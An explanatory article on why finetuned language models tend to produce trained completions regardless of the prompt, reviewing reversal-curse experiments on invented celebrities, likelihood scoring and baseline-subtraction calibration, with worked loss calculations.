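# Why finetuned language models give trained completions whatever the prompt says

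## What does finetuning teach, and what is conditional generalisation?

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then often finetune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to suit it to a trade, a style or a set of new facts. Finetuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. It tends to work well when the prompt, the text a user gives the model, resembles the training examples. On other prompts, a finetuned model can give a completion that training rewarded even though the prompt calls for a different one. Such a model may have learned to link each prompt to its completion, or only to produce whichever completions were common in the training data.

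### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training compares this distribution with the token that came next in the text. The penalty, or cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With base-2 logarithms the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a half gives one bit and a quarter gives two. If the next word was "all", the loss in this example is about 1.2 bits. The probabilities of the other words affect the loss only indirectly, because probabilities add up to one and any probability given to "the" is unavailable to "all".

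An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. At each new position, the model receives the true text so far, even if it had predicted something else. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing.

Finetuning normally uses the same loss on new data. Each example typically pairs a prompt, x, with a target completion, y, the text that the loss rewards the model for producing after x. The probability of a completion several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the losses add:

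loss = −log p(y|x) = −[log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + …]

Anything that raises p(y|x) on the training pairs lowers this number. The formula is indifferent to how the model gets there.

### Which tokens count as targets

The finetuning loss can apply to the whole text or only to the completion. Whole-text loss, as used in the original training, makes every token a target, including those in the prompt. For a prompt x and completion y, this loss is −log p(x) − log p(y|x). Completion-only loss keeps just the second term.

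Engineers call the second option masking the prompt, which is a slightly misleading name. As Sebastian Raschka explains in a guide to the practice, the prompt stays in the model's input, and the loss on the completion still adjusts the weights that process the prompt. Masking only leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss. Without it, if a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the response has 50, about 95% of the terms in the loss concern the prompt, and training mostly rewards the model for reproducing what users write.

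Developers usually use completion-only loss when they finetune a model to follow instructions. However, *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that whole-text loss often did better, especially when long instructions came with short outputs or there were few training examples. Intermediate weighting is also possible. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI's finetuning service once gave prompt tokens a default weight of 0.01, against 1 for the completion, but withdrew the option in January 2024.

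Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, finetuned five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of prompt weight and response weight, 525 runs in all. The conventional setting never had the best average benchmark score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and full weight on both prompt and response had the best score in only one. Choosing the best weights for each pairing brought an average relative gain of about 6.55%. Some of that gain probably comes from selection, since the best of 35 settings will usually beat any one setting chosen in advance, and in several pairings the gain was under 1%. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that full weight on the response encourages a model to memorise response patterns. That is close to the worry about common completions, but benchmark averages can't separate this explanation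 from others.

### Common completions and fitting completions

A toy dataset makes the distinction exact. Take four prompts and four answers:

- "The baker is" → Ada
- "The miller is" → Bruno
- "The potter is" → Clara
- "The tailor is" → Dov

Each pair appears equally often, and each name is a single token. The baseline probability of a completion, p(y), is its probability averaged over prompts. For Ada it is 1/4. The conditional probability, p(y|x), is the completion's probability given one particular prompt. For Ada it is 1 after "The baker is" and 0 after the other three prompts.

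Now imagine a predictor that cannot use the prompt at all. The best it can do is give each name 1/4, at a cost of two bits per example. Betting more heavily on one name doesn't help: with 1/2 on Ada and 1/6 on each of the others, the average loss rises to about 2.2 bits. The two-bit floor is the entropy of the answers, H(Y). A predictor that uses the prompt can put probability 1 on the right name every time and pay nothing, so the conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is zero here. The gap between the floors is the mutual information between prompts and answers:

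I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits

It measures how much the prompt is worth to an ideal predictor.

Most of the fall in the loss can come from learning which names are possible answers, without learning which prompt each name goes with. Suppose that before finetuning the model gave each of these names a probability of one in a million after such prompts, a loss of about 20 bits. Learning that the answer is always one of four names brings the loss down to two bits. The model can remove 18 of the 20 bits without using the prompt, and only the last two depend on who does which job. The one-in-a-million figure is made up, and a real model need not learn in that order. Still, when completions are unfamiliar and come from a short list, a steep drop in training loss is poor evidence that the model has linked them to their prompts.

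Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, extend the comparison to predictors with limited powers. They define each entropy as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can reach, with or without the input. The family must include predictors that ignore the input, a condition they call optional ignorance. If the family contains every possible predictor, the definitions reduce to the ordinary entropies above. Otherwise, the usable information can be far smaller than the mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message, which carries all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Likewise, a training set can contain the answer to a question in a form that a particular model, trained in a particular way, cannot use.

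The gap can also be measured. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) finetunes two models, one on the real inputs and one with an empty string in place of every input, and subtracts the loss of the first from the loss of the second. It warns about overfitting, which matters most for the model trained on the real inputs because that model can memorise them.

### Conditional generalisation and its neighbours

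Conditional generalisation means choosing the completion that fits a new prompt, rather than one that was common in training. In the toy village, a new prompt might be "The person who bakes the bread is". No training example contains it, but anyone who had learned the four facts and knew what bakers do would answer Ada. Harder tests require the model to use a fact in the opposite direction or combine two facts.

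Four idealised models show how this differs from what a training loss measures. The memorising model in the table has learned only the four pairs and behaves like the baseline on any other wording.

| Model | Loss on the four training prompts | Loss on four reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Baseline probabilities only | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Memorised pairs | 0 bits | 2 bits |
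| Conditional generalisation | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last two models can't be told apart on the training data, where both depend on the prompt and reach the H(Y|X) floor. They differ only on new prompts, where the memorising model favours trained names regardless of what the prompt says, as the prompt-blind model does on every prompt. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show how a model will respond to even a slightly reworded prompt.

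A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when its loss is low on the training examples but higher on fresh examples of the same kind. Shi and colleagues report this pattern in their comparison, where completion-only loss gave a lower training loss than whole-text loss but a higher loss on new instruction data. The memorising model overfits in this sense. The model with only baseline probabilities does not, because its loss is two bits on both training and fresh examples, so a developer who checked only for overfitting would pass it. A high loss on fresh examples also doesn't show which wrong answers a model gives, so it can't establish that the model prefers trained completions.

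Forgetting is a different problem, in which finetuning damages an ability the model already had. In the Google DeepMind study *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues guarded against it in one dataset by mixing question-and-answer examples into the training documents, so that the model would not get worse at answering questions. A model can keep all its old skills and still fail to produce a newly learned fact when a new prompt calls for it.

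### Facts in the prompt, and scoring by likelihood

A model can also be given new facts in its prompt. In in-context learning, the model uses facts or examples from the prompt, with no change to its weights. Lampinen and colleagues compared this with finetuning by placing whole training sets, or large parts of them, in the prompt before the question. The two methods can have quite different effects with the same material. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes finetuning as a shift in the model's general distribution over text, P(X), while prompting draws on the distribution given a context, P(X|C). In the paper's example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model finetuned on that list, with no list in the prompt, does not give 64 high probability straight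 away, although it picks up the counting pattern if the sequence continues.

Researchers often test either kind of learning with likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model finds most probable as its answer to a multiple-choice question, without showing it the options. To test whether a model judges a review favourable, for example, one computes the probability of "positive" and of "negative" as the next word and takes the larger. Listing the options in the prompt is a different test and can give quite different results. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a set of science questions, Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the options hidden and 72.4% with them listed, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. Hiding the options also leaves the score open to bias. *How to Evaluate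 When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that an option's raw likelihood partly reflects how likely it is regardless of the question, which is why some evaluators subtract that baseline. Without this correction, a distractor, meaning a wrong option, can win simply because finetuning has made it probable whatever the prompt says.

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) finetunes models on sentences about invented people, including Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". Barrington's name always comes before her description and Hawthorne's always comes after his, so only Hawthorne's name is a target that follows a description. This is true even with the loss on the whole text, which Berglund and colleagues used when tuning their smallest model, because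 Barrington's name is then a target only where no description precedes it. A person who had read the training sentences could easily complete "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is". But in an experiment of this design, Lampinen and colleagues found that the finetuned model always preferred names that had been targets in training, whatever the description, so it prefers a composer's name even after the description of a film director.

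## What did the experiments with invented celebrities find?

The people in that experiment come from a dataset that Berglund and colleagues built in 2023 for the reversal test, which checks whether a model trained on "A is B" can give A when prompted with B. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They treat this as tentative evidence, since they couldn't see the training data and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to be guarded about private individuals. Invented people suit the test better than real celebrities because the experimenters control all the text about them that the model is trained on.

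### Three groups of thirty

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions for 90 people, whom they split at random into three groups of 30. Daphne Barrington is in the name-first group and Uriah Hawthorne is in the description-first group. People in the third group, the both-order group, are described in both orders, in separate sentences. This group was included only to help the model, which might learn from it that such facts can be reversed and apply this to the other two groups.

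Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. That makes 900 examples for the name-first group, 900 for the description-first group and 1,800 for the both-order group, or 3,600 in all. No example mentions more than one person.

Berglund and colleagues finetuned four sizes of GPT-3 on this material and then tested them with wordings they had kept out of training. They took the model's most likely answer and counted it as correct only if it matched exactly. The largest model, GPT-3-175B, did well when the prompt followed the trained order. It produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given a description from the description-first group, and the right description 50.0% of the time when given a name from the name-first group. Part of that gap arises because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

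In the untrained direction, the name-first group scored 0.0% and the description-first group scored 0.1%. Berglund and colleagues tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on GPT-3-350M, the smallest GPT-3 model, and 12 on Llama-7B, a model from Meta, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero. They also built a larger dataset, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. After training on it, GPT-3-350M retrieved description-first names 99.9% of the time in the trained order but scored 0.0% on both groups in reverse.

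Berglund and colleagues come closest to saying what the models wrote instead when they remark that reverse accuracy was no higher than a model would get by outputting random names from the description-first group. Taken literally, such guessing would score zero, because the groups share no people and a description-first name is never the right answer to a question about a name-first person. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives the score for this kind of guessing as 1/30, or 3.3%, but that is the rate for guessing among the 30 name-first people.

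The remark compares scores and doesn't describe the model's output. A model would score zero if it answered every description with a description-first name, but also if it made up names or gave none at all. Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities and found that the right name was no more likely after its description than a random one, but they give no count of the wrong answers.

Berglund and colleagues make a similar suggestion about another experiment, in which they finetuned Llama models on 1,100 instructions of the form "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". For 1,000 of these, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. They tested the models on the other 100. Accuracy stayed below 7%, against more than 80% when the instructions gave the question before the answer. In a footnote, they observe that 7% is more than a model would get by giving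 trained answers at random. They explain that answers are related in meaning to their questions, so a model can do better by giving a trained answer on the right topic. If the Llama models did this, the question would have influenced which trained answer they gave, even though they had not learned which answer went with it.

### Gemini and the four names

In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues reused the celebrity data but changed the test. They finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the likelihoods it gave to four names after each description. One was the correct name, which always belonged to a name-first person, and the other three were wrong names picked at random.

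Random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right. Gemini scored close to that before finetuning, which suggests that the dataset had not leaked into its original training. With the entire training set in its prompt, it got nearly every question right. Berglund and colleagues had already found that GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt, but that prompt contained only the fact and three worked examples. Gemini had to find the relevant fact among thousands of sentences.

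After ordinary finetuning on the same sentences, Gemini scored near zero. It was much worse at picking out the right person than before finetuning, when it had seen no facts about these people.

In one sentence, Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the preference for trained names, writing that the finetuned model "always prefers those (incorrect) celebrity name completions that were seen as ...". This is the clearest statement of the behaviour so far, but the paper gives very little support for it. It shows the celebrity results as bars in a chart, without counts of how often names from each group won, examples of the wrong choices or probabilities. The researchers could easily have seen such a pattern, since likelihood scoring produces a number for each of the four names on every question, but readers can't check a claim as strong as "always".

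The evidence also comes from one model family. Lampinen and colleagues list this among their limitations, but argue that it is reasonable to extrapolate because other researchers had found the reversal failure in several models. This argument reasonably supports extrapolating the low accuracy. It gives much less support to extrapolating the preference for trained names, because a model can fail the reversal test without that preference.

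### Which names were targets?

The word "targets" in that sentence is ambiguous. When the loss covers the whole text, the names in the name-first examples are targets too, for instance after the opening words "Ever heard of". If Gemini was trained this way, all 90 names were targets, and a preference for names seen as targets would not favour the wrong names over the right one. The explanation would then work only if "targets" means names that the model had learned to produce after a description.

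If the loss was computed only on completions, and the names in the name-first examples were in the prompt, the sentence can be taken literally, because those names would never have been targets. The result would also be less surprising, since training would have raised the probability of the other names without directly affecting these.

Lampinen and colleagues don't say which loss they used. For the GPT-3 experiment, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, report that Berglund and colleagues used a "sequence-to-sequence" objective, and contrast it with their own loss over the whole document. This implies that GPT-3's loss covered only the completion. But Berglund and colleagues, who ran the experiment and are the better authority, state in their appendix that the loss covered the whole text for GPT-3-350M, both in their search over training settings and in the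 run on the larger dataset. The larger models reused the batch size and learning rate chosen in that search, so they probably had the same loss. GPT-3 therefore had practice in predicting the names in the name-first examples, though never after a description, and it still scored zero.

It is also not entirely clear which groups Gemini was trained on. Lampinen and colleagues mention only a name-first set and a both-order set, which total 2,700 examples in the original data, but they report 3,600, which is the total with the description-first group included. Gemini was most likely trained on all three groups. If so, 60 of the 90 names followed a description somewhere in training, and the 30 in the name-first group never did.

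On that assumption, the explanation is at least consistent with the reported score. Suppose the model always prefers any of the 60 names to any of the 30 name-first names, and otherwise guesses. It can then be right only when all three wrong options are also name-first people. If the wrong options are drawn at random from the other 89 people, this happens in about 3% of questions, and guessing among four names gives a score of just under 1%. If there was no description-first group, the same calculation gives a score of about 3%. Either score could be described as "near zero". If the wrong options had all come from the name-first group, the model would have scored about 25%, so they must usually have included people from another group.

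In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) finetuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on a version of the data with 120 people. They added 120 examples that ask for a random name from the dataset and give no description. They explain that a model must see the names as target tokens to have some probability of generating them. The added examples would seem unnecessary for this purpose if the name-first sentences already made the names targets, which suggests that the laboratory's usual loss leaves them out. This is only a hint, but two of the three authors had also worked on the 2025 experiment.

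After ordinary finetuning with the extra examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed to name people from their descriptions, even when Chaudhry and colleagues let it try up to 16 times per question. Its written answers were sampled with some randomness, so a model that picked evenly among the 120 names would have given the right one at least once in 16 tries about 12.5% of the time. Gemini evidently wasn't picking evenly. It may have kept to the names that had followed descriptions, as Lampinen and colleagues would predict, but the follow-up doesn't list the wrong answers.

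The extra examples also did not even out how often each name was a target. The target in each one is a name drawn at random from the 120, so 120 draws would miss about 44 names, unless the paraphrased versions of these examples drew new ones. The names that followed descriptions also had their ordinary training sentences, so they were probably targets much more often. The experiment shows that a few appearances as a target are not enough, but it cannot show whether the model favours names that followed descriptions or simply names that were targets more often.

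### Other models, and one wrong answer

The failure also occurs in other models. Lin and colleagues finetuned eight models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on the name-first and description-first groups, leaving out the both-order group. When open-ended questions described the name-first people and asked for their names, the models scored between 0.0% and 3.9%. These scores may be too high, because the marking counted overlapping words and did not require an exact match. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the scores of the seven models that Lin and colleagues checked changed by at most two percentage points, so the models had not simply become worse at answering questions.

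*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, scored near zero after finetuning with ordinary next-token prediction. The loss covered the whole sequence, so the model was certainly trained to predict the names even in examples where the name came first. In the same paper, a training method that also makes the model recover a hidden name from its description reached 45.0% on the celebrity data.

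The table gives the scores for naming name-first people from their descriptions after ordinary finetuning.

| Study | Model | Were name-first names ever targets? | Form of answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | GPT-3-175B | Probably | Written | 0.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | Eight Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models | Yes | Written | 0.0–3.9% |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Unclear | Most probable of four names | Near zero |
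| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B | Yes | Written | Near zero |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, for some or all | Written, up to 16 tries | "Completely fails" |

The three most recent studies are not fully independent, because Arslan Chaudhry of Google DeepMind is an author of all three. Lin and colleagues, who worked mainly at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, provide the best independent check. None of the models is from 2026.

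Only one row of the table compares the right name with specific alternatives. In the other experiments, the model could write any answer, and a low score doesn't show what it wrote. Those experiments replicate the failure to retrieve the right name but not the preference for trained names, which is still supported only by the Gemini 1.5 Flash experiment.

Lin and colleagues also ran a version with four names listed in the prompt, and the same models picked the right name-first person 65% to 78% of the time. The models had clearly learned something about which names went with which descriptions. But when the right answer was a name-first person, the other three options were also name-first people, so a strong preference for description-first names could not have affected the results. This version both listed the options and removed the description-first rivals. The scores can't show how much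 each change contributed, so they don't establish that the models only needed a reminder of the options.

The paper does print one wrong answer, and it doesn't fit the explanation well. When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the finetuned Llama-2-13B answered Cora Bellingham. The multiple-choice version of the question lists Bellingham alongside Daphne Barrington, and the options all come from one group, so Bellingham must also be a name-first person, whose name never followed a description in training. The loss covered the whole text, so her name was a target in the loose sense, but so was Barrington's. One answer from a different model, printed as an illustration, is weak evidence against a claim about Gemini, but it does show that a model can fail the reversal test by producing a name that never followed a description in training.

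Wrong answers can also come from the prompt itself. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) trains models on family relations and tracks how often they answer "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Part of the training data encouraged this copying. With one version of that data, the model never learned the reversed facts, and its rate of copied answers reached about 60%. None of the five celebrity studies includes a similar tally, which would record, for each wrong name, whether it had followed a description in training and how often it had been a target.

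## Why is a score near zero different from guessing?

A model that writes its own answer can score zero just because it doesn't know the answer, since almost everything it could write is wrong. The near-zero score that Coda-Forno and colleagues report for Gemma is of this kind. Gemini, however, had only four names to choose from, so a model that knew nothing about the people should have got about a quarter of the questions right. It would be unlikely to do much worse by chance. If each of the 30 name-first people came up once, a guesser would miss all 30 about once in 5,600 attempts.

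A fixed preference among the names isn't enough to push the score below chance either. Suppose a model ignores the description and always ranks the names in the same order. If the right name and the three wrong ones come from the same pool, the right name is as likely as any other to rank highest, so the model still scores about 25%, however strong its preferences are. It scores lower only if it systematically ranks the right names low. That could easily happen in the celebrity test, because every right answer was a name-first person and many of the wrong ones probably were not.

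### Baseline plus association

In likelihood scoring, an option's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it after the prompt. This splits into two parts:

log p(y|x) = log p(y) + log [p(y|x) / p(y)]

The first part is the baseline, which is how likely the name is after descriptions in general. The second is the association, which is how much more or less likely this description makes the name. Statisticians call the association pointwise mutual information, and its average over matching prompts and completions is the mutual information between the two in the toy village.

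The equation holds for any model by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, but it separates two ways the right name can rank below a wrong one.

Suppose, with made-up numbers and natural logarithms, that the right name, Daphne Barrington, has a baseline of −10. The three wrong names all followed descriptions in training ("trained names"), and each has a baseline of −5. If the description has no effect on any of the four names, each wrong name is about 148 times as likely as the right one. When the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the right name gets 0.2%.

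Suppose the model has learned something about Barrington, and her description adds 4 to her name's score. That makes the name 55 times as likely as before, but it is still less likely than any of the other three.

| Association of the right name | Its score | Score of each wrong name | Its share of the four | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −5 | 0.2% | Wrong |
| +4 | −6 | −5 | 11% | Wrong |
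| +6 | −4 | −5 | 48% | Right |

Accuracy depends only on which name comes first, so it is zero in the first two rows. A near-zero score therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about the right name.

A score near zero doesn't rule out a negative association, in which the description makes the right name less likely. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) trained transformers, the usual type of language model, on synthetic pairs. As the trained answers became much more likely, the probability of the right answer in the untrained direction stayed the same or fell. This is a raw probability, so it could have fallen because the prompt made the right answer less likely or because that answer became less likely after any prompt.

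A high baseline can also make a model look better than it is. A model finetuned on sentences about one person might give that person's name after any description. It would then get a perfect reversal score on a test that asked only about that person.

### How strong the preference must be

If the model always prefers a trained name, and the wrong options come from all the other 89 people, its expected score is just under 1%, as calculated above. But a weaker preference might also give a score near zero. We can check this roughly by giving each trained name a weight of, say, 10 and each name-first name a weight of 1, and assuming the model picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight. When the options come from all three groups, the three wrong names include no trained name in about 3% of questions, one in 21%, two in 45% and three in 30%. Averaging over these cases gives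 the first column of scores below. These are rough calculations, not results from Lampinen and colleagues.

| Odds that a trained name beats a name-first name | Wrong names from all three groups | Wrong names from the name-first and both-order groups | Wrong names all trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 to 1 | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 to 1 | 5.5% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 to 1 | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
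| Always | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues say only that they chose the wrong names randomly, so it isn't clear which column applies. But odds of 3 to 1 would give a score of at least 10%, which few people would call near zero, so Gemini's preference was probably around 10 to 1 or stronger.

The trained names probably did not win for a reason unrelated to training, such as their length. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that adding up log-probabilities favours the shorter of two sequences, and that dividing by length only replaces this with a bias that depends on how the text splits into tokens. But Berglund and colleagues assigned people to the three groups at random, so the names in one group should not be much shorter than those in another. If they were, Gemini would probably have scored below chance before finetuning too, but it scored close to chance.

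### Right names and random names in GPT-3

The only published log-probabilities for these names come from GPT-3. For each name-first person, Berglund and colleagues gave the finetuned model ten new prompts containing the description. They averaged the log-probability of the right name over the ten prompts, and did the same for a random wrong name. They repeated this for three finetuning runs at each of four model sizes, and used a paired t-test on each run to compare the two averages.

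The table shows the random name's average lead in nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits. A lead of one nat means a name is about 2.7 times as likely.

| GPT-3 size | Lead of the random name in each run (nats) | p-value in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.15, 0.43, 0.97 | 0.77, 0.47, 0.15 |
| 1.3B | 0.99, 0.28, 0.45 | 0.11, 0.62, 0.43 |
| 6.7B | 0.80, 0.56, 0.94 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.07 |
| 175B | 0.19, 0.70, −0.28 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.62 |

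No run shows a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the random name is ahead in 11 of the 12 runs. A difference in baselines would have this effect. The random names came from the finetuning set, and if that means all three groups, about two thirds of them had appeared after descriptions in training, while none of the right names had.

The 12 runs are not independent, so together they are closer to one experiment than to twelve. They all use the same 30 people and the same training sentences, and they may use the same random names. If GPT-3 already found a few of the right names unlikely before finetuning, those names would pull down the average in every run. If the runs were independent, like coin tosses, a result at least this lopsided in the random name's favour would happen only about 0.3% of the time, but that figure overstates the evidence here.

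The lead is also small, averaging about 0.5 nats, which makes the random name about 1.7 times as likely as the right one. If trained names had been ahead by 5 nats, as in the worked example, the average lead would have been about 3.4 nats, but the lead is below 1 nat in every run.

The p-values also imply that, in most runs, the lead varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 3 nats. Half a nat is small by comparison. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the right name would still have beaten three random names about a fifth of the time. GPT-3 would therefore probably have scored a little below chance on Gemini's test, not close to zero.

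This is a reason not to assume that every model with the reversal failure has Gemini's strong preference. Gemini may have acquired a much stronger preference than GPT-3 did, perhaps because of different training settings. Alternatively, the random names for GPT-3 may have come mostly from the name-first group, and the comparison would then have hidden any preference for trained names. Berglund and colleagues don't say which groups the names came from.

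The comparison also doesn't show that the association was zero. If a description raised the right name's log-probability by half a nat, but the random name's baseline was one nat higher, the random name would still lead by half a nat, as it does on average here. Measuring the association requires comparing the same name's log-probability after its own description and after other people's descriptions.

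### Subtracting the baseline

Researchers had already found this problem in models they had not finetuned. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is also a good answer but isn't one of the options. This leaves little for the rarer phrase "Whirlpool bath", so a common word such as "Cup" can get a higher probability.

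Their solution is to subtract each option's baseline:

corrected score = log p(y|x) − log p(y|neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short text that suits the task but contains no question, such as "? the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues chose this over an empty prompt because estimates made without context varied widely.

One of their results closely resembles Gemini's. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 17.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Picking the option with the highest baseline, without looking at the question, scored 10.0%, so the wrong options tended to be more likely phrases in themselves. With the baseline subtracted, the same model scored 42.8%. It had a fair amount of knowledge that the raw score didn't reflect. No finetuning was involved, so this shows that a model can score below chance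 despite having relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show that this happened with Gemini.

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) developed a similar correction for classification. On a dataset with equal numbers of examples from 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". To measure such biases, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be classified with a placeholder such as "N/A". They then divided each answer's probability on the real text by its probability on the placeholder. This raised the largest GPT-3's score on the 14 topics from 22.0% to 59.7% with no worked examples in the prompt. They left the relationship between calibration and finetuning to future work.

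Subtracting the baseline doesn't always help. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered the largest GPT-3's score from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers there are often stock phrases, so a high baseline is a clue that an answer is right. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared ways of adjusting the scores and found that this one worked best for two thirds of the models on one benchmark and for none of them on another. In the celebrity data, though, a name's baseline after finetuning mostly reflects the group its owner was assigned to. That group has nothing to do with who directed a film, so there is a good case for subtracting the baseline.

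The neutral prompt can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks in which a model judges whether one text follows from another. Putting "N/A" in place of both texts pushed the model towards saying yes, apparently because they matched. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the test data and averages over several samples. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and found that biases towards particular answers still persisted, both after calibration and in models finetuned to follow instructions.

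Evaluators still use these methods. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies Holtzman's correction to three benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) measures the evidence for a claim by taking its log-probability after a prompt that calls for facts and subtracting its log-probability after a prompt that calls for falsehoods.

For finetuned models, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) has a better substitute for a neutral prompt. In one experiment, it finetunes GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 mathematical functions with meaningless names, then asks the model to define each function. A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" whichever function the question names, so the baseline is the average probability of that same answer when the question names a different function. GPT-3.5 without the finetuning would be a poor baseline because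 it often refuses to answer, which makes the finetuned model look better than it should.

### A fairer test of the celebrities

The same method would suit Gemini. For Barrington's name and each of the three wrong names, one would take the name's score after Barrington's description and subtract its average score after other people's descriptions.

The average has to leave out each name's own description. Suppose a trained name has a probability of 97% after its own description and a log-probability of −5 after each of the other 89. Its average probability over all 90 is about 1.7%, which is a log-probability of about −4. The trained name's corrected score after Barrington's description would then be −5 + 4, or about −1. If the model has learned nothing about Barrington, her name is equally unlikely after every description, and its corrected score is 0. Her name would beat every trained name,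 but only because the model has learned to match those names with other descriptions. Leaving out each name's own description makes all the corrected scores 0, so the names tie.

If Gemini's near-zero score came entirely from baselines, its corrected score should be about 25%. A higher score would mean that descriptions make the right names more likely, even though the model doesn't choose them. A score still well below 25% would suggest that descriptions make the right names less likely, and the preference for trained names would then explain at most part of the near-zero score.

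It would be even simpler to take all the wrong options from the name-first group, so that they match the correct option in exposure. Lin and colleagues did this, but they also listed the options in the prompt. If the options were hidden, as in Gemini's test, any score reliably above 25% would show that the model had learned something about which name goes with which description.

Lampinen and colleagues come closer to this in another part of their paper, where they finetune Gemini on made-up facts about categories with nonsense names. The wrong options in this test are true of something else in the dataset. For example, if the right answer is "gruds are rony", a wrong one might be "gruds are zept", where the training text says telk are zept. A model therefore can't find the right answer just by picking words that were common in training. On reversed facts, ordinary finetuning scored above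 chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because the facts are connected, so other facts in the training text can support the reversed one. The fairer wrong options may also have helped, but the two tests differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

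## Why does training make a completion likelier after every prompt?

A name can gain a high baseline because a training step on one prompt also changes what the model predicts after other prompts. The size of the change after another prompt depends on how similar the model's internal states are on the two prompts.

### One training step

As a model reads a prompt x, its layers produce a long list of numbers, the hidden state h(x), from which it predicts the next token. Each token y in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output weights w_y. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the token's score, or logit:

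z_y(x) = w_y · h(x)

The model then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's has a log probability one nat higher.

For simplicity, suppose that each name is a single token and that training changes only the output weights. If a training example pairs prompt x with target y, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η makes these changes:

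- The target's weights, w_y, increase by η (1 − p(y|x)) h(x).
- The weights of every other token k, w_k, decrease by η p(k|x) h(x).

The step adds a scaled copy of the prompt's hidden state to the target's weights. After a different prompt, x′, the target's logit therefore rises by

η (1 − p(y|x)) h(x) · h(x′)

The product h(x) · h(x′) is large when the two hidden states are similar. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the target's logit after x′. But prompts that should be completed with a person's name probably have similar hidden states, because the model has to predict the same kind of word after each. The trained name's logit then rises almost as much after the other prompts as after the one it was trained on.

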